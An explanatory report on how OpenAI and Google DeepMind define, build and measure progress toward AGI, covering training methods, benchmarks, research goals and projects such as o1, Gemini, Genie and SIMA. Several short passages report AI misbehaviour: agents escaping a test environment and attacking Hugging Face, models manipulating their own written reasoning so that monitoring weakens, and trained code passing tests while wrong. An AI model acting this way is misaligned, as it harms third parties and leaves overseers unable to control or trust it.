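# How OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue artificial general intelligence, and how progress toward it is assessed

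## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and how are today's systems built?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence system with the breadth of human ability. For most of the field's history, researchers built programs that could do only one thing, such as play chess or read handwriting. An AGI would handle unrelated tasks, as an educated person does, including some its makers never planned for. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015. The founders of both meant to build AGI, but the two companies define it differently, and much of the disagreement over whether AGI is near or already here comes from that difference.

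### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argues that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each push rival powers into an arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, and it needed only the competence its job required. Gubrud was concerned with whether a machine could replace the person who runs a mine, flies an aircraft or plans a battle.

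The people who popularized the term had not read him. In the early 2000s, two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001. Goertzel was lukewarm about the name but preferred it to "strong AI", which already had a separate meaning in philosophy and made every existing program "weak" by contrast.

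Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) gave the term its technical sense, as a name for a body of work that they believed had none. Its opening chapter, "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", contrasted general intelligence with "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. A general system had to be broad, but it also had to learn from its surroundings and teachers, and get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem with experience. Goertzel and Pennachin therefore excluded the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles by breaking a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with each one, because it did not learn. They also conceded that human intelligence "is not all that general", which makes the human standard a lower bar than unlimited intelligence. Most people,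 for example, are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean by it

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, the statement of principles behind its mission, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the Charter to April 2018 and finds this wording unchanged since at least March 2019. The definition resembles Gubrud's in that both judge a machine by whether it can take over a person's job.

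The phrase is hard to apply because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill. OpenAI's Charter also does not specify which humans the system has to outperform, whether physical work such as bricklaying counts, or how to test whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at one time used a different definition, based on profits. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI, writing only that it should benefit all of humanity (Altman, 2026).

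Google DeepMind's researchers define AGI by comparison with the human mind. Burnell and colleagues describe the goal as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses almost the same words in an interview on CMSWire and adds "and I mean all". He includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists, so the system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, not just solve an existing one. The definition has been stable. In September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in their launch essay they again require all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, although the institute's essays do not represent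 Google's official view. Hassabis also repeated the requirement for the full range in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

"All" is also ambiguous. It could cover what nearly everyone can do or whatever any human being has ever done, and Legg has a separate name for each. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and "full AGI" if it can also produce new scientific theories or compose symphonies. Hassabis defines AGI in the stricter sense.

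An example shows how far apart the two companies' definitions can come.

Suppose an insurer installs a system that settles claims, drafts letters, reconciles the accounts and maintains the website without supervision, and does so better than the staff it replaced. Suppose also that similar systems do as well in most other offices, and that most paid work is office work. In March the insurer adopts a new method of assessing flood damage. The system reads the forty-page guide and applies it correctly, but the next morning it has retained nothing and has to read the guide again. A new employee would stop needing the guide within a few weeks. By December the system has settled nine thousand flood claims and is no better at spotting a doubtful one than it was in March.

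By the Charter's definition this is AGI. It is autonomous and it outperforms people at most paid work, and OpenAI's wording does not require anything else. By DeepMind's definition it is not. Burnell and colleagues list learning among the ten mental faculties that they think general intelligence needs, and they hold that AI systems should be able to acquire new knowledge and skills over time and retain them. (The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills.)

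The gap may be narrower in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If enough paid work depends on skill that builds up on the job, the forgetful system would also fall short of the Charter's definition, but only a study of actual jobs could show how much work depends on such skill. The insurer might also let the system keep a file of lessons from past claims. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of mechanism, so if the file made it as good as a practised employee, they would have little reason to deny that it had learned. However, it is unclear whether written notes can carry that kind of skill.

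Conversely, a system might qualify as Legg's minimal AGI but be too slow for any employer to want. It could match ordinary people in every mental ability yet need six hours for a software fix that takes a programmer ten minutes. This slowness might not disqualify it, because Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, as something that depends partly on hardware and does not fit well as a mental faculty.

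### How companies build a current system

The insurer's forgetful system is fairly close to what companies sell today, and it forgets because of how they build it. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in stages.

The longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. Software splits an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one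 in a hundred. The program uses calculus to find which way to shift each parameter to make the penalty slightly smaller, shifts them all, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Although nobody teaches the network geography, it has to store a good deal of it in its parameters to keep predicting the word after "The capital of Australia is" and millions of phrases like it.

After pretraining, a network continues text, so it may follow a question with four more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it. Developers usually train it next on good answers written by people, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training adjusts it toward those that earn reward. For a language model, the action is a piece of writing. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, for example, the model might write sixteen solutions, and a program might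 find that five reach the right answer. The training then changes the parameters to make writing like those five more probable and writing like the rest less so. For computer code, the reward can come from running tests. A letter of condolence has no such check, so developers ask people which of two drafts they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. These methods strengthen whatever scores well, which is not always what the developers wanted, since code can pass every test and still be wrong.

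The same procedure produces reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing several thousand tokens before answering gives the model more calculation to work with and lets it try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Because the reward depends on the final answer, training favours whatever ways of working tend to produce correct answers. Burnell and colleagues see substantial evidence that this kind of thinking is valuable in AI systems, but they warn that internal thoughts may be difficult or impossible to evaluate.

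A model on its own only turns input into output. To get work done, it needs a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Together, the model and harness can form an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. The harness gives the model the goal, a list of tools such as a browser or a code editor, and a record of everything so far. The model writes a request, for example to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the record and runs the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness also has to shorten the record or save parts of it elsewhere.

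None of these rounds changes the model's parameters. Training usually ends before the product reaches customers, so a model that reads the flood guide on Tuesday is unchanged on Wednesday. It can use the guide while the text is in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, and it can reread notes saved by the harness. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context.

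### Benchmarks, human baselines and contamination

Claims about how close these systems come to AGI rest largely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as four hundred physics questions with a point for each right answer. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's. It is harder to establish how much researchers can infer from a score beyond a system's performance on those tasks. Burnell and colleagues point out that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower performance, for people as well as machines, and they recommend testing each ability in several formats. They also note that a system's results can vary greatly when it repeats the same task, so a single run is weak evidence.

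Judging whether a system that scores 80 percent is as good as a person also requires a human baseline, which is the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, with the same instructions and response format as the AI system. The choice of group can decide the result. If such adults average 35 percent on the physics questions and working physicists average 90, a system that scores 80 is far above the human average but worse than a typical physicist. A representative sample suits DeepMind's definition reasonably well, at least in Legg's minimal sense, but it suits the Charter badly, because an employer who needs accounts reconciled compares the system with an accountant.

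Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a score nearly worthless. Pretraining data covers so much of the web that it may well include a public benchmark or a forum thread working through its questions, and the model may then produce the right answer from memory. Burnell and colleagues have the same concern about solution strategies, because a system that has already seen the trick to a puzzle in training shows little by using it. They recommend held-out tests, whose makers keep the questions private, with an independent third party auditing both the tasks and the results. In March 2026, they judged that many of the best existing benchmarks were fully public and so open to contamination. The drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check them for faulty questions and have to trust whoever holds them.

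Agents are also harder to assess because their scores reflect both the model and its harness. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting the model with the whole score to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its components and the model's score alone would not show how the product performs in use. But tools can change what a test measures. For example, a quiz on historical dates tests searching instead of memory if the system can search the internet. The researchers argue that, at a minimum, the people used as a baseline should have the same tools as the system.

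## What is OpenAI trying to build, and by what research?

OpenAI's most urgent aim is a system that can do AI research, which it expects to speed up everything else it wants to build. That priority is recent. In its first years, the company tried several routes to AGI at once, then narrowed its work to a few kinds of model that improve with more computing power.

### The early projects

In June 2016, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals. It wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language and ask about unclear ones, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. It also planned to measure progress by scoring how well an agent achieved its user's goals across games, robotics and language tasks. The founders warned that their current ideas would not be enough.

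Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, joined in early 2017. In a podcast interview reproduced in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he remembers the lab as very academic, with many ideas but little interest in scaling (improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters). The lab soon became more interested in scaling. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's strategy, Pachocki (2026) writes that around 2017 several projects gave consistently better results as they grew. He lists self-play (a program improves by playing against copies of itself), robotics, and recurrent networks (an early type of neural network for language).

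The language project looked minor at the time. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network that researchers trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Although the network was given no labels showing which reviews were favourable, it learned to represent the difference, almost entirely in a single unit. A simple classifier that used the network's internal values scored 91.8 percent on a standard test of sentiment, against a previous best of 90.2. It could also match earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples. This saving in labels mattered more than the small gain in accuracy, which came from one small dataset. It meant that a network could learn something useful from plentiful raw text before anyone labelled examples for it. Pachocki now regards this line of work as the precursor of the GPT models.

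Self-play also worked. OpenAI's programs for the video game Dota came up with their own strategies, although Pachocki concedes that people could have found ways to beat them. Robotics went less well. The robotics team got a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, but OpenAI later disbanded the team. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had thought that self-generated data and reinforcement learning would take the team very far, but he concluded that some components were missing from the perspective of AGI (quoted in Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). He also blamed a shortage of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that the company moved to fields where data was plentiful.

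These results led OpenAI to seek far more computing power than it had originally planned for and to start judging ideas by whether they would scale. Pachocki still follows this approach, reserving a large share of the company's computing power for the most scalable methods, even when spreading it over many small projects would bring quicker gains. Before backing a method, he asks whether the researchers understand it, whether it will scale and whether later work can build on it.

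### From GPT to reasoning models

OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018 by pretraining a network on a large collection of text. Pachocki had been excited about these models since GPT-3 because they could learn from instructions and examples in their input. The company expected to scale them for a long time before they became popular. Pachocki had thought video generation would be the first big success and that OpenAI would have to make sacrifices to keep its text research going. Instead, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022 as a modest research preview, succeeded first.

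The GPT models wrote well but struggled with basic mathematics. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, a team called MathGen was working on high-school competition problems while colleagues launched ChatGPT. The breakthrough came in 2023, when researchers combined a language model with reinforcement learning and gave it extra computing time to work through a problem before answering. None of these techniques was new on its own. TechCrunch gives the code names "Q*" and "Strawberry" for this work. Pachocki refers to what appears to be the same line of research as "RLSlow", which had its first convincing results in mid-2023.

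Evidence that the training of reasoning models would scale convinced Pachocki. He and a colleague, Szymon Sidor, spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". OpenAI then set up a team called "Agents" to develop the method, and diverted staff and chips to a larger project that became o1, its first reasoning model.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier GPT-4o solved an average of 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 percent. It reached 83 percent when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a trained scoring model picked from 1,000. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent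 thinking. OpenAI plotted both trends against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power.

OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same conditions as the human contestants. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When the researchers allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The system could often write a correct program somewhere among thousands of attempts, but it could not reliably identify which one was correct. This limits its usefulness to employers, few of whom have a contest grader to check the attempts. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for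 some ordinary writing tasks.

OpenAI responded by scaling the method and trying to extend it to work that is harder to check. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that large-scale reinforcement learning kept improving performance as computing power increased. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5 then combined fast replies and long reasoning in one product. Noam Brown, a researcher who helped create o1, told TechCrunch that the company had also found general techniques for teaching skills that are hard to verify, and had used them in a model that earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

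Pachocki thinks tasks with no clear answer and tasks that take a long time are difficult for a similar reason. Someone who spends a year on a mathematics problem will know at the end whether the proof works, but deciding what to do on the first day is an open-ended question. A system that works for days therefore has to judge its own partial progress, much as it would in law or medicine. He was optimistic about this in the spring of 2026, but in September he wrote that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

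GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September 2026, belongs to this line of reasoning models. Pachocki writes that such models can now operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. The models have also become better at breaking into computer systems. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

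### Why OpenAI stopped making videos

By April 2026, OpenAI had shut down video generation. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the company did not have enough computing power to develop both its Sora video models and its GPT models, which are built very differently. It did not even have enough for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems for its users. OpenAI kept image generation and speech because both run on the GPT architecture.

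This decision differed from the one to close the robotics team, because no experiment had shown that video models were a dead end. Brockman called them "incredible" and said OpenAI would continue the Sora research for use in robotics. This revives its 2016 goal of building a household robot, but by a different route. He was betting that the GPT models could reach AGI, and when Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by focusing on them, he answered "absolutely, yes".

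### The three goals and their dates

On June 8, 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out what OpenAI was now working toward:

- an automated AI researcher, meaning a system that speeds up and increasingly automates research while people can still steer it;
- a faster economy, through scientific progress and higher productivity, with widely shared gains;
- a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, to use in whatever way they choose.

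They described this as the company's third phase. In the first phase it did research, and in the second it also sold products and learned from how people used them. The task now was to make advanced AI abundant and cheap enough for every person and organisation to benefit. Three months later Pachocki listed much the same goals and called the first goal "by far the most urgent".

It is also the only one with dates. In the autumn of 2025, Pachocki had presented a timeline of September 2026 for a system with the abilities of a research intern and March 2028 for an automated researcher. He distinguishes the two by how long the system can work alone and how precisely someone has to specify the task. An intern can test a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way. A full researcher could start from an instruction as vague as "Go solve alignment", the problem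 of getting AI systems to act as people intend and by human standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announces that the company has reached that goal.

The wording of OpenAI's 2028 target has become less ambitious. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the original aim as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, "in tandem with our own researchers". In September, OpenAI described a system that works under human supervision. Some of the difference may come from The Decoder's paraphrase, but a system could meet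 the later descriptions with much less autonomy than the first required.

### Why AI research comes before mathematics

Mathematics used to guide OpenAI's work on reasoning. Researchers can make a problem as hard as they like and still tell whether an answer is right, whereas the quality of software is much harder to judge. They could also see plainly what the models lacked, since for years the models could not solve even simple problems, and later could solve those but not International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By the spring of 2026 the models had moved on to research-level problems. Pachocki still saw some value in mathematics, because skill in it carries over to AI research and many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. However, he thought the models were now capable enough to change the economy, and he wanted to judge new ones by their usefulness in the real world.

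In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says he believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but he considers two other matters more urgent. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He expects this to decide who leads the field, as access to computing power did after 2017, and he calls it the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. Unlike a better theorem-prover, which would be one more useful product, an AI system that is better at AI research could improve every later model, including its mathematics.

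The other is alignment. Pachocki worries most about generalisation, because a model may behave well in situations like those in its training and badly in new ones, and nobody has a satisfactory theory that predicts how it will behave in them. He doubts that people will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Automated researchers could work on the problem and help build defences against dangerous AI systems that other people release. As evidence that alignment benefits from general progress, he notes that OpenAI's main method for checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before answering, became possible only once it had built reasoning models.

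### How this fits with a call to slow down

The same essay argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he wants governments or outside auditors to enforce. Kahn finds the argument circular because Pachocki proposes to address the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI while also asking developers to slow down.

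Pachocki answers by distinguishing what one company should do from what the whole field should do. He writes that the current path leads to automated research, which OpenAI has to pursue to remain at the frontier, but he does not think that greatly accelerating research is necessarily the right collective choice. OpenAI's 2018 Charter similarly said that the company had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on AGI's effects, but warned against a competitive race. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI was to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Pachocki instead proposes common limits for all developers.

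This removes the plain contradiction but leaves a practical problem. If alignment and capability advance together, a system that speeds up one will probably speed up the other, and Pachocki admits that alignment may not progress fast enough. He also reports that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI would be relying on automated researchers to help with alignment while finding it harder to tell whether those researchers are aligned. In its September report, the company acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

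OpenAI slowed some of its work twice in the summer of 2026. After a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Other research continued. In August it restricted work on Astra again because of early evidence about the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by more than half, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. The restrictions limited the riskiest model but barely reduced the total amount of such training, so an agreement to slow AI development as a whole would also have to cover what companies do with the computing power it frees.

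### How the goals compare with the Charter

An automated researcher would do a demanding part of what the Charter calls "most economically valuable work". It would have to choose its own next steps over weeks, recover from failed experiments and produce results that experts value. Research is also highly paid, and few people can do it.

But AI research is only one occupation. Suppose that in March 2028 an engineer asks a system to make a model better at long conversations. The system spends three weeks designing and running experiments, and finds a method that OpenAI adopts. That would go a long way toward meeting the target, but it would be little evidence of whether the same system could run a hospital ward, fit a kitchen or negotiate the sale of a business. AI research also suits an AI system unusually well, because the work happens on computers the company controls, much of it is programming,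 and many experiments give a numerical measure of whether an idea helped.

The 2028 target does not require the system to outperform anyone, either. AI systems might do half of OpenAI's research by taking on the work that people find tedious, while staff still choose the questions. In its September report, OpenAI says it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main obstacle to further progress. OpenAI could therefore automate a large fraction of its research and still need people.

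In OpenAI's plan, the automated researcher would affect the rest of the economy indirectly, by helping to build better models that then take on other kinds of work. Altman and Pachocki believe that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. Their second and third goals are closer in breadth to the Charter's definition of AGI, but neither has a date or a threshold. Economic growth could speed up because people work faster with AI tools, even if no system outperforms them at most jobs. The goal of a "personal AGI" for everyone concerns access, and the June plan does not define the term.

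In that plan, Altman and Pachocki also reject a future in which AI automates everything, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. This is compatible with the Charter, because the Charter defines AGI by what a system can do, and a society may choose to keep people in jobs that a machine could do better. Employment figures alone therefore could not show whether OpenAI had built AGI as the Charter defines it.

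## What is Google DeepMind trying to build, and by what research?

Google DeepMind is trying to build a system with all of a person's mental abilities, which its founders wanted mainly for the sake of science. They described their plan as first solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. For about a decade, the laboratory worked on the first step mostly by training agents in games and other simulated worlds. Its Gemini models grew out of research on language, and the company is now trying to combine the two lines of research.

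### Why the founders began with games

Hassabis designed video games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he studied memory. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories, also had trouble imagining new scenes. He saw the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and as a source of ideas for algorithms, though DeepMind never set out to copy it cell by cell.

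In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program that describes an environment is K bits long, the environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. Nobody can calculate the total, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Still, the definition pointed researchers toward getting one agent to do well in more and more environments.

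Reinforcement learning suited that aim because it requires only actions and a reward. Games provide both, since the score can serve as the reward, and a computer can run them thousands of times with little computing power.

### From Atari to Gato

DeepMind's first well-known system, DQN, learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. One of its developers was Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory. For each joystick action, DQN's network estimated how much reward would follow. Training moved that estimate toward a target, which was the reward the action had just earned plus 0.99 times the network's estimate for the best next action. If an action earned 1 point and the best next action was estimated at 5, the target was 5.95. DQN also stored its past actions and kept learning from random samples of them, a technique its developers compared to the way the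 brain replays recent experience.

DeepMind first demonstrated its DQN algorithm on seven games in 2013. By 2015, the same algorithm with the same settings had learned 49 games, and on 29 of them it reached at least three quarters of a professional games tester's score. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Although the algorithm was general, DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a network that had mastered Pong could not play Breakout.

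AlphaGo played only the board game Go, so it was narrower than DQN, but it could plan. Go has too many possible positions for a program to check them all, so AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. It then searched ahead only along the lines that looked best. It learned first from the games of strong human players and then by playing against itself. In 2016, it became the first program to beat a world champion at Go (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*).

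AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned without any human games, starting from only the rules and random play. At each move its search found a better choice than the network would have made alone, and training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The better network made the next search stronger. The same algorithm learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), again with a separate network for each. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

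AlphaZero still needed the rules programmed in so that it could look ahead. Few problems outside board games have rules that anyone can write down completely. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned its own model of how a game responds to moves and used that model to search ahead. Without being given the rules, it matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned to play Atari games.

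None of these systems could carry what it learned from one task to another. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was a single network trained on 604 tasks. DeepMind converted its training data, including words, patches of images, button presses and the joint movements of a robot arm, into tokens and trained the network to predict the next token, much as a language model does. With a single set of about 1.2 billion parameters, Gato could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half the score of the expert systems whose behaviour it had learned from.

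Gato could do many kinds of tasks, but it learned mostly by imitating recordings of other agents, not by improving through its own play, the method that had made AlphaZero strong. The evidence that learning one task helped it with another was mixed. When the researchers adapted Gato to tasks they had held back from training, its earlier training helped with some, but on the Atari game Boxing a network trained from scratch did better.

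### Gemini

Language models offered another way to build a system that can do many tasks. Gato needed recordings for each of its 604 tasks, but a large language model can attempt a task nobody prepared it for if a user describes it in words. Another Google laboratory, Google Brain, was already working on such models. According to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*, ChatGPT caught Google off guard, and in 2023 the company merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.

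The merged laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. It trained them from the start on text, images, audio, video and code together, instead of attaching separate vision or speech systems to a finished language model. A user could photograph their physics homework and ask where the working went wrong, and one network would read the handwriting, interpret the diagram and explain the mistake.

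Google DeepMind turned to reasoning next, a few months after OpenAI's o1. In March 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced "thinking models", Google's term for reasoning models. Google also offers Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on a problem and explores several lines of thought in parallel. Google worked with scientists to upgrade the mode, and the company's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* presents the upgrade as a tool for research problems that have no single correct solution and only messy or incomplete data. AlphaZero's search could work toward a definite result because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but research problems of this kind don't provide one.

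Gemini 3 followed in November 2025. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on September 30, 2026, for programming, office work and defence against cyberattacks. It became generally available two weeks later. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that it matched GPT-6 Astra on a composite index of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Argon can also write up to a million tokens in one output, compared with 128,000 for Astra, which gives it more room on long tasks. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* notes that Argon came first in a set of tests covering tax, law, finance and coding, but trailed Astra on one test of software engineering and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on another.

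More versions followed quickly. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Carbon as Google's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google DeepMind has since reported results for another version, Neon, which scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. A lead of two to four points on an index made up of several tests is weak evidence of how general a system is. The range of Gemini's uses is better evidence, and it extends beyond office work. According to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reports that Argon scored 87 percent on ERQA, a benchmark of reasoning about the physical world, and suggests using the model to plan the movements of humanoid robots. However, ERQA consists of multiple-choice questions about images, so a high score does not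 show that a model can make a robot grasp or lift an object.

### Genie and SIMA

Two Google DeepMind projects, Genie and SIMA, address the difference between describing an action and carrying it out. Genie generates virtual worlds that a player can move around in, and SIMA is an agent that acts in them. The projects continue the laboratory's early work with games, but now a neural network generates the game.

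Genie is a world model, meaning a model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The first version, from February 2024, was trained on 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. The videos included no record of the players' button presses, so Genie had to infer the controls. One part of the system compared successive frames and assigned the change between them one of only eight codes. Because there were so few codes, they came to represent things a player can do, such as moving left or jumping. Another part learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. To play, a person supplies a starting picture and chooses a code at each step, and Genie generates the next frame.

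Genie 2 followed in December 2024 and produced three-dimensional worlds, most of which lasted under a minute in the company's examples. Genie 3, from August 2025, creates a world from a written description and redraws it 24 times a second as the user moves. The world stays consistent for a few minutes. If a user paints a wall, walks away and comes back within about a minute, the paint is usually still there. Genie 3 does this without a map of the scene, using only the frames it has already generated. Users can also change a world by typing, for example to make it rain.

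SIMA works from the image on the screen and controls a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's code. Google DeepMind trained the first version on commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, using recordings of people following spoken or written instructions. It could carry out about 600 basic skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder. An agent trained on many games did better in each of them than an agent trained on that game alone. This was evidence that experience in one environment was helping in another, whereas DQN had needed a new network for every game.

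SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built around a Gemini model. It can explain what it intends to do and follow indirect instructions, such as to go to the house that is the colour of a ripe tomato. On a set of complex tasks, the first SIMA completed 31 percent and people completed 71 percent. SIMA 2 completed roughly twice as many as the first SIMA, and it also did better in games that neither had trained on. Its developers acknowledge that it still struggles with long tasks and precise mouse movements, and that it remembers only a short stretch of what it has done.

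The two systems can also work in a loop. Suppose a researcher prompts Genie for a flooded farmyard at dusk. Genie generates the first view, and a Gemini model sets a task, such as reaching the barn without entering the water. SIMA presses a key, Genie generates the result, and the two repeat this until the attempt ends. Another Gemini model then scores the attempt, and SIMA trains on the record in its next round. Google DeepMind has shown SIMA 2 acting in new Genie 3 worlds, and has used tasks and scores from Gemini to improve the agent without further human demonstrations.

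Google DeepMind thinks AGI needs world models, mainly because agents could practise in them. An agent that learns by acting needs many places to practise, but people can build only so many games, and real robots are slow and break things. A world model could supply an endless series of new situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. The company also defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities. People can imagine what will happen if they pull out the bottom box in a stack, so such a system must be able to do so too. According to the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, Hassabis names world models and continual learning among the things AGI still requires.

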